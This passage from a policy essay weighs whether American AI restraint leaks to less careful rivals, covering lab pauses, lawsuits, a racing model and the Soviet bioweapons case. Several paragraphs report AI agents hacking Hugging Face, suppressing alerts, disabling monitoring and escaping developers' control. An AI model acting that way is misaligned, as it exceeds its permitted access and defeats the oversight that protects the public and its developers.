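The largest American developers chose to meet European rules rather than leave the market. Signing the EU code of practice reduces paperwork, and *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government complained that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign, which suggests that it too thought the European market gave Brussels some power over them.

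Signing the code doesn't prove that a company became more careful. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI described in July 2026 how its safety work matches the code. But OpenAI had published its own safety framework long before the code existed. The code also didn't stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind from weakening their earlier promises to pause near a danger threshold. Better evidence would be a test or delay that a company introduced because of the code and then applied in America.

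The three companies with the best grades in the Future of Life Institute's safety index all signed the code in full, while Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't sign. Mistral also signed in full, though it came last in the index. Companies that refuse the code must still obey the Act, but the Commission will have trouble enforcing it against Chinese developers whose model weights people have already downloaded.

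European rules can also spread through other governments, though a law's resemblance to the AI Act doesn't prove that lawmakers copied it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on AI in sensitive uses, like the AI Act. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, much as the European code does. But its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European one, and it grew out of California's own dispute over SB 1047.

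### Whether the Act answered public pressure

The leakage argument is about voters forcing a government to slow AI down, but very little of the AI Act came from such pressure. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT made AI an everyday topic. Officials wanted to set common rules for the European market and protect safety and basic rights. Lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, as those models became more important.

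The omnibus also came mostly from above. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the EU's diplomatic website, traces the series of simplification laws to a call by EU leaders. Business groups had asked for relief, and the European Parliament approved the omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Uuk describes a later open letter in which safety groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to fully enforce the rules on frontier models.

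One part of the law does respond to public anger, the ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. It followed a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, and began to apply less than five months after the omnibus was signed into law. But it covers only the sale and use of such systems. Under the regulation, the ban shouldn't prevent companies from developing models that are technically able to make the images, so xAI can keep training its next model as before.

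## How pressure can slow careful companies more than careless ones

The AI Act gives every company that sells in Europe the same duties. Pressure on American developers is often less even. Voluntary commitments restrain only the companies that make them, and companies that disclose accidents give material to prosecutors and reporters. Only some companies have staff, customers or investors who object to risk. Local opposition can delay a developer that waits for a permit more than one that builds first. If this pressure mostly slows the careful companies, frontier work could become more dangerous even if none of it moves abroad.

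The Future of Life Institute's grades are a rough guide to which companies are careful. Anthropic came first and OpenAI second, while xAI had the lowest score of the American companies.

### Promises that bind one company

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the delay and several other measures as first steps towards rules he wants made law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier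 before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project expects a much smaller effect. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the group estimates that delaying pretraining while Anthropic's other research continues will push back dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though it suspects the true delay is slightly longer. The group expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. The wait would then delay the full automation of that research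 by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

A 14-day wait usually sets a company back by less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would multiply the speed of research by *m*, a wait of *w* days sets the company back by *w* × (1 − 1/*m*) days. For a model that makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait means a setback of 2.3 days. For one that doubles the speed, the setback is seven days. The setback grows as models become better researchers, but it never reaches 14 days per model. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it" (Häggström, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits would delay the last of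 those models by less than 84 days.

Häggström's complaint is also a reply to the worry about careful companies, because if Anthropic's measures delay it by only days or weeks, its rivals gain no more than that. The pretraining pause may not have slowed Anthropic at all. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another points out that Anthropic has also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow it more than the pause does.

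Companies have made stronger promises but have weakened them under competition. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. The third version, from February 2026, makes the company's restraint depend on its lead over competitors, so it can stop waiting once they catch up. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These changes limit how far a careful company will fall behind, because it can drop a promise that would hold it back too much. They also mean that one careless competitor can give several careful companies grounds to relax their own restraints.

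The pauses of summer 2026 fit somewhat better with the worry that pressure slows careful companies more. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). Anthropic, which has the better safety grade, stopped some training for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). But the incidents differed, and two pauses are too few to establish a pattern.

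### What disclosure costs

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its agents, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations, found break-ins by Claude models, and disclosed them. A company that never searched would have had nothing to disclose and, unless a victim noticed, no bad publicity.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI partly supports the idea that openness can hurt a company. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16, 2026, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta drew on OpenAI's own publications, including one reporting that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and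 disable monitoring, and another finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta would have had less to quote if OpenAI had not studied these problems or had not published the results. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

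But the main allegations are about secrecy. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI couldn't have kept the July attack quiet, because it says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

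OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). If other labs with similar problems have not been sued, then Anthropic, which voluntarily disclosed its break-ins, has fared better than a company accused of hiding them. That would be a counterexample to the claim that disclosure attracts lawsuits, though an imperfect one, because the attack on Hugging Face was so large that it would probably have drawn a prosecutor's attention however open OpenAI had been.

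The fines might be small. Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. It would be far higher if the court counted every user OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. An order to change how it tests models could slow the company more than a fine.

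Another lawsuit penalises companies for speaking in favour of caution. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction. The Associated Press reported that on September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent business, but not Meta, alleging that their leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

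The antitrust suit covers both careful and careless companies, since xAI has to defend itself too. It mainly discourages companies from discussing a slowdown with each other. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. A company that slows down without consulting its competitors runs much less antitrust risk, but it gets no assurance that they will slow down too.

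### Staff, customers and investors

Employees who worry about catastrophe can embarrass the companies that hire them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said the labs were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's alignment work, stayed, but he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite both. A company that avoided hiring such people would face fewer public resignations and less internal argument.

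Amodei argues that cautious staff are an advantage. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that candidates sometimes name a practice to show they fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want. He also objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set this example, which encourages others to race too.

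The use of outside evaluators is one test of Amodei's claim. In September, he committed Anthropic to giving them the same access as employees. Altman promised the same, and an agreement at the White House later that month included similar recommendations for six companies. The practice spread to competitors within weeks, as Amodei would predict, although recruits may have had little to do with it. But working with evaluators takes a company little time. Rivals would have to give up much more to follow a company that sacrifices months of progress, and Amodei has no comparable example of a long delay spreading through the industry.

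Investors could restrain a careful company by punishing it for going slowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that capital "bets on speed", and cite an estimate that Anthropic made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with bills that large needs its revenue to keep growing. Even so, Anthropic announced its delay only 11 days after raising $81 billion in its stock market debut, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. By December 4 its shares stood about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune. Many things move a new stock, so this doesn't prove that investors approved, but it suggests they didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster, as one would expect if the true delay is two or three days.

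### Building before the permit

xAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, is the clearest example of a developer that built first. It takes power from gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The civil rights organisation NAACP alleges that xAI and a subsidiary installed turbines there between August and December 2025 without air permits, and that the site had at least 27 of them by April 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Together they can generate at least 495 megawatts. A developer that applied for permits first would have given opponents a chance to object before the turbines ran.

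xAI did not simply ignore the authorities. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines would be exempt, because they sat on trailers and would each stay less than a year. A federal judge ruled on October 30, 2026 that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and let the NAACP's suit go ahead. By then xAI had been using the site for many months.

The Trump administration also sided with the company. It asked the court for permission to join the case as a plaintiff and dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*, and the court refused on October 19. The Justice Department also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the department could end the suit (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). A developer's political allies can therefore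 affect how much local opposition hurts it, regardless of how carefully it trains its models.

The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court treated the whole plant as one violation lasting a year, the maximum would be about $45 million. If it counted 27 turbines separately, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre $550 million, which would be about $2.7 billion for 495 megawatts. On these rough figures, building first could pay even if the court imposed the highest penalty. An order to switch off the turbines would hurt the company more, because it would take away the capacity.

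xAI combines a low safety grade with a readiness to build early, as the worry about careless companies would predict. But the two needn't go together. A company can be patient with planning boards and reckless with its models, or the reverse. xAI's speed also hasn't put it ahead of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

### How rivals respond when one lab slows down

A company that slows down alone might lose its place to a rival without making anyone safer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this with three competing labs and no foreign rival. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future earnings of all three. If they avoid one, each lab keeps a business of a certain value, and one lab also wins a commercial prize. Lab *n* finishes in month *T*ₙ and wins the prize with probability

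*p*ₙ = e^(−*κT*ₙ) / Σₘ e^(−*κT*ₘ).

Here *κ* measures how much it helps to be early. Gan sets it at 0.075 a month, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

Before accepting another month's delay, a lab weighs the danger that the month would remove against what the month would cost. Let *V* be the reduction in the industry's cumulative hazard, *N* the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate and *π* the prize's share of the industry's total value. A racing lab accepts the delay only if

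*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because each lab bears only one *N*th of the danger its own speed creates. The last term represents the lab's fear of losing the prize. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% and a prize worth half the total, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If a rule delayed all the labs together, none would fall behind, and the industry would accept the delay whenever *V* was at least 0.25%.

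If all three labs race, they spend half their compute on capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, the same as for the full-speed leader in Gan's two-country model. The table compares restraint by one lab with the same restraint by all three.

| Share of compute for capability research | Rivals' share if one lab adopts it | Chance of catastrophe if one lab adopts it | Chance of catastrophe if all adopt it |
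|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The rivals slow down a little in every row, so one lab's restraint reduces the total risk. But Gan warns that rivals respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up if the prize is worth less than three times the business that each lab keeps anyway.

In Gan's model, all labs are equally careful, but the case that matters most here is one where they differ. Suppose one careful lab accounts for only a tenth of the industry's cumulative hazard. If it stopped and its rivals carried on as before, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 71%. If the rivals' hazard then rose by more than about 11%, for example because the careful lab no longer shared its safety research, total risk would be higher than if the lab had continued. So pressure that falls mainly on careful companies can do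 net harm even if it raises their rivals' hazard only modestly.

The model can't show how strong the race is, because Gan chose *κ* to make racing labs spend half their compute on capability research. Its comparison of rules is more useful. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord includes xAI and Meta, so it is less lopsided than a promise by Anthropic alone. But it is voluntary, has no penalties and does not mention speed.

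In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab can still choose its research share and still gains as much from being early. It could make the race safer, though. If all three labs raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. If they devoted the same share of compute to safety under a common limit on capability research, the chance would be 4%.

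The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could raise the same antitrust questions as the September lawsuit. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying joint research and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits of cooperation against the harm to competition. He thinks the model supports treating safety standards and limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output, though it doesn't prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

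### Whether state laws remove the handicap

Binding rules for every frontier developer are the obvious remedy, and Gan's figures support them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are already laws of this kind.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
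| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Usual deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The thresholds are low enough to cover all the leading American companies. California counts the revenue of affiliates, so xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, would be covered even if its own sales were low. But a new lab with rich investors and few customers would avoid the main duties. So would a company that reached a dangerous capability with less computation, perhaps by distilling another company's model.

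Compulsory reporting should help companies that look for their own accidents, since their competitors must report too. California keeps the reports out of public records, which reduces the bad publicity. But the state's definition of a serious incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception to get round its developer's monitoring can count only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many of the 80 incidents that OpenAI admitted to might not qualify, so a company that published its own list would still be disclosing more than the law requires.

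California's law could put careful companies at a further disadvantage. It requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, but largely lets the developer decide what to promise. A company that makes detailed commitments therefore risks more penalties than one that makes vague ones. Bonta's suit creates a similar disadvantage where it relies on OpenAI's safety assurances, although his public-nuisance claim doesn't depend on them. Rules that set the same minimum precautions for everyone would avoid this problem. So would liability based on fault, which Amodei wants to keep alongside any new law, because careless companies would then pay more.

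California's and New York's penalties are too small to change a large company's plans. A year's delay to a single 100-megawatt data centre costs $550 million, or about $1.5 million a day. California's maximum fine for a violation is less than one day's delay, and New York's higher fine for repeat violations equals about two days' delay. By comparison, a European fine of 3% of turnover would be $15 million for a company at the $500 million threshold and $1.5 billion for one with a turnover of $50 billion.

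Neither state limits how fast a company may develop its models. A competitor of Anthropic can use a new model to help develop its successor the day training ends without breaking either state's law.

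## The American renunciation of biological weapons and the Soviet programme

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. Less than three years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty giving up biological weapons, although its leaders had already approved a huge secret expansion of their own programme. This case looks more like what people fear from an American AI slowdown than any other, but it supports the leakage argument only if the Soviet Union expanded because America had stopped.

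### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

In 1969 the United States was under heavy criticism at home and abroad for spraying toxic herbicides in Vietnam, and *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, considers this a likely factor in the decision to renounce biological weapons. But herbicides are chemicals, and Nixon restricted chemical weapons much less. He promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals, and he kept a stockpile for retaliation. If protest had been the deciding factor, he would probably have given up more of the weapons people were protesting against. Protest more likely helped to put both kinds of weapon under review, and other considerations determined which one to give up.

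One of those considerations was military. American officials judged that biological weapons had little military use because their effects were slow and hard to control. The United States also had nuclear weapons, and Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled the president saying that America would answer a germ attack with a nuclear one.

The review suggests that the United States also wanted to keep poor countries from acquiring a cheap weapon that could counter its nuclear arsenal. Secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, so in this account Nixon was misleading other governments when he suggested the weapons weren't worth the effort. The two motives are compatible, because biological weapons add little to the power of a country with thousands of nuclear warheads but a great deal to the power of a country with none. The United States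 therefore had more to gain from a world without biological weapons than from having its own.

Nixon hoped that other countries would follow his example. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, he backed a British treaty proposal that only Canada had supported until then, and spoke of the "examples that we set today". Research on defences continued, and the formal order, Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, required officials to review the country's remaining biological research every year.

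### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union at first opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons but changed its position in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed on April 10, 1972, and in force since March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site verification from the British draft. Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan, in a 2009 case study of Nixon's decision, dispute that the draft provided for on-site verification. The final text did not provide for it, and a government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

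In April 1974 the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. It employed an estimated 30,000 to 40,000 people and secretly reported to the military's General Staff. Together with the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, it ran 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. Few of the staff officially knew what the work was for. According to a University of Maryland (2013) slide presentation, only 30 of the 4,200 employees at one large institute had clearance to know about the offensive programme.

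The secret nearly came out in 1979, when anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. The wind carried them over part of the city and on to six villages, and at least 68 people died, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the Convention. The United States couldn't prove its case because the Convention gave nobody the right to inspect the plant.

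Defectors eventually supplied the proof. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, fled to Britain in 1989. In the spring of 1990 the American and British governments privately asked the Soviet Union to end the programme. Biopreparat's deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, brought a draft denial to the deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov, who told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) describes documents that show Soviet leaders debating how to keep up the deception. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it to American and British leaders.

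In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed. Alibekov defected to the United States that autumn and became known as Ken Alibek. Russia also agreed to let American and British visitors into its military laboratories, but its negotiators dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996. When Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014, three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

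### Why the Soviet programme grew

The Soviet programme began in 1928, before the United States had one, so American restraint can't explain why it existed. At most, that restraint could explain why the programme expanded in the early 1970s.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | No programme | Secret decree starts the programme |
| 1943 | Programme begins | Programme continues |
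| August 1967 | Programme continues | Secret decree orders preparations to match the American programme |
| November 1969 | Nixon ends the offensive programme | Programme is stagnating |
| 1970–1971 | Army destroys its stocks | Scientists propose weapons based on genetic engineering |
| End of 1971 | Destruction of stocks continues | Central Committee approves a large expansion |
| April 1972 | Signs the Convention | Signs the Convention |
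| April 1974 | – | Government founds Biopreparat |

American work on biological weapons had encouraged the Soviet programme well before the United States renounced them. Several Soviet weapons scientists said the programme was strengthened in the 1950s mainly because of an article and a book by Theodor Rosebury, who had worked on the American programme during the Second World War. The former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff found a reference to the 1967 decree in the index of closed Communist Party files. It cited evidence of a large American programme as the reason for Soviet preparations.

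By the late 1960s, the Soviet programme was making so little progress that military commanders considered closing it, according to one of its scientists. Many officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also backward, because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, credits two men with reviving the Soviet programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant and politically ambitious biochemist, wanted money to bring genetic engineering to the Soviet Union. He told Soviet leaders that the Americans would probably use it to make weapons. He is supposed to have said that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though the quotation may be apocryphal. Several former weapons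 scientists agreed that he was the programme's most influential backer. His ally in the military was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the programme since the 1950s and wanted to save it.

Sam Altman's 2017 request for government money to match a supposed Chinese AI project followed much the same pattern. People who want money for a technology have a reason to claim that a rival is already building it, and secrecy makes the claim hard to check.

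Zilinskas lists six factors behind the Soviet decision:

- the existing programme, which gave supporters an institutional base;
- a civilian biotechnology industry that could provide cover;
- scientists who wanted funding and warned of American efforts;
- a military that habitually copied new Western technology;
- the hope of an advantage in a war with America or China;
- a good chance of keeping the work secret.

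This list doesn't include the end of the American programme. Two of the factors, the scientists' warnings and the habit of copying, depended on Soviet leaders thinking that America was making progress. But the hope of an advantage gives the leakage argument some support, because a secret weapon is more useful if the enemy has stopped working on biological weapons and isn't preparing defences. The University of Maryland presentation lists the chance to gain a "unilateral advantage" among the possible Soviet motives.

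The dates are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Leitenberg puts the approval at the end of 1971, two years after Nixon's announcement. Zilinskas dates the decision only to between 1969 and 1971, so Soviet leaders might have begun to favour expansion before Nixon spoke.

All these accounts rest on thin evidence. The relevant Russian archives are closed, and the scientists who talked to researchers did not have access to decisions at the top. Pasechnik never read the memorandum in which Ovchinnikov is said to have proposed the programme; colleagues told him what was in it. A two-volume study based on interviews with senior Soviet military planners doesn't contain the word "biological". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their joint history that, after more than a decade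 of research, they could not determine why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to use them against.

### What Soviet leaders believed about America

The United States tried to show that it had given up biological weapons. Reporters watched it destroy them, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to the army's former laboratories, which were becoming a cancer research centre. He complained that the visit was superficial.

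Inside the Soviet programme, KGB officers told scientists that America was still making biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same, but they never showed any evidence. In one version of the story, Nixon had closed the military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies, which would have been very hard to disprove. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth but didn't necessarily pass it on. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for their projects.

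American intelligence agencies made the problem worse. From about 1965 the FBI and the army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological weapons to mislead its scientists. After Nixon's announcement they also used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA did not find out until early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year. Soviet leaders could therefore have received the false reports while they were considering Ovchinnikov's proposal. Garthoff (2000) asks in *Polyakov's Run* whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

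Experts disagree about how much harm the deception did. In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called it a "horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced Soviet suspicions and caused a massive expansion of work on anthrax. In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the Convention. Both judgements can be right, because the false reports could have enlarged one part of the programme without causing the violation.

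Leitenberg's main evidence is that Communist Party documents never mention the false reports and that none of the former Soviet officials and scientists he interviewed had heard of them. This is only weak evidence that the reports had no effect, because the documents date from 1986 to 1992, at least 15 years after the decision, and very few people knew how the leadership had made it. A better reason to doubt that the deception was decisive is that Smirnov and Ovchinnikov could cite plenty of other alarming claims about America.

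Soviet officials continued to believe, or pretend to believe, that the United States still had a biological weapons programme until the Soviet Union dissolved. In May 1990 Lev Zaikov, the party secretary responsible for the defence industry, told Gorbachev in a memorandum about the Soviet programme that the United States had one too. Soviet intelligence had by then searched for an American programme for almost two decades without finding one.

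The two explanations have opposite implications for a slowdown. If Soviet leaders expanded their programme because they knew America had stopped, American restraint gave them an opportunity, as the leakage argument predicts. If they expanded it because they thought America was still working on the weapons, more convincing restraint might have led to a smaller Soviet programme. The evidence is stronger for suspicion than for opportunism, though neither may have mattered as much as the ambitions of Ovchinnikov and Smirnov.

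### Whether restraint failed and what it cost

American restraint did not stop the Soviet Union from expanding its biological weapons programme into the largest in history. If that expansion would have happened anyway, the leakage rate was zero, so the expansion alone doesn't establish a high rate.

However, the Soviet expansion was so large that even a small causal effect would have produced a high leakage rate. If the expansion was ten times the size of the programme that Nixon closed, and his decision caused 10% of it, the leakage rate was 100%. Nobody can say whether his decision caused none of the expansion, 10% of it or more, so a rate that high can't be ruled out.

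The United States seems to have lost very little through its restraint. It gave up the ability to retaliate with biological weapons but could still use nuclear ones. The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in a war. The Bangor Daily News describes plans to follow a nuclear attack on American cities with waves of disease, but Leitenberg found no Soviet delivery system for biological weapons that could have reached the United States beyond Alaska. Europe and China were in more danger. An American biological arsenal would have done little to protect them, because it could not have prevented or cured disease, and America already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

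Trusting the treaty may have done more harm. Western countries were poorly prepared for biological attack, and American intelligence about the Soviet programme was "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s. Leitenberg's account implies that the Soviet Union cheated for well over a decade before Western governments had firm evidence. This harm came from the lack of inspections, though, and the United States could have given up its weapons without relying on a Soviet promise.

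Restraint also brought benefits. It removed the risk that an American weapons plant would have an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk. It made the Convention possible, and no government today openly defends having biological weapons. Nixon's decision may also have discouraged some poorer countries from acquiring the weapons, though Iraq later built a production plant.

Under the earlier formula for the change in risk, *L* × *f* − *h*, Nixon's decision reduced total risk if the leakage rate was zero but increased it if the rate was 100%, because the secretive Soviet programme was probably more dangerous than the American one. Even so, the United States might have been no safer if it had carried on. The 1967 decree suggests that a continuing American programme would have given Smirnov a true argument to add to his case for expansion.

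### How far the case applies to AI

Nixon's decision required little sacrifice, and that is the part of the story that applies least to AI. He gave up a weapon that had no customers and that his own advisers thought had little military value. The Pentagon's leaders want AI urgently, and more than a billion people use it. Slowing down frontier AI could make American companies poorer and American scientists less productive, which giving up biological weapons did not.

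Nuclear weapons are also a poorer substitute for AI than they were for biological weapons. They could still deter a country with better AI from attacking the United States, unless that AI helped it disable the American arsenal. But they can't write software, discover drugs or defend a power grid against hackers, and a president who slowed AI would be giving up those benefits.

The case is also a poor test of whether a follower keeps advancing after the leader stops. Nixon closed a weapons programme, but the science behind the new Soviet weapons came from Western universities, which kept developing genetic engineering and publishing the results. In terms of Gan's model, the leader had hardly slowed down. The Soviet programme might have grown much more slowly if Western biology had stopped in 1969. A halt to frontier AI research would cut off much more of what a follower could learn than Nixon's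 decision did.

Earlier American work still helped the Soviet Union after Nixon's decision. Leitenberg finds that almost every line of research in the new Soviet programme had a visible precedent in the American one, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its weapons. Rivals could likewise keep using what American AI companies published before a slowdown.

Large AI projects are harder to hide than biological weapons programmes. A plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and Biopreparat did enough civilian work to make its cover believable. A frontier AI developer needs a great many advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Rivals can find buildings and power lines that large in satellite images. But the images don't show whether the computers inside are training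 a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would face a problem similar to telling a vaccine plant from a weapons plant. Better algorithms and distillation also reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given capability, which makes projects easier to hide.

Chinese AI companies are also much more open than Biopreparat was, because they have to attract customers. They publish leading models, and foreigners can measure how capable those are. This openness could disappear if the Chinese government moved the most advanced work into a secret military project.

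The dispute over Soviet motives is relevant to AI because a rival's decision to speed up may have more to do with its own scientists, officials and companies than with anything America does. Analysts who want to predict how China would respond to an American slowdown should ask who in China would gain from a faster programme, what those people tell the leadership about the United States, and whether Chinese leaders would believe the slowdown was real. Votes against data centres are public, but Beijing might still suspect that American companies or the Pentagon were continuing in secret, as Soviet officials did after a tour of the empty laboratories. American intelligence agencies could make such suspicions worse by spreading false reports, as they did in 1970.

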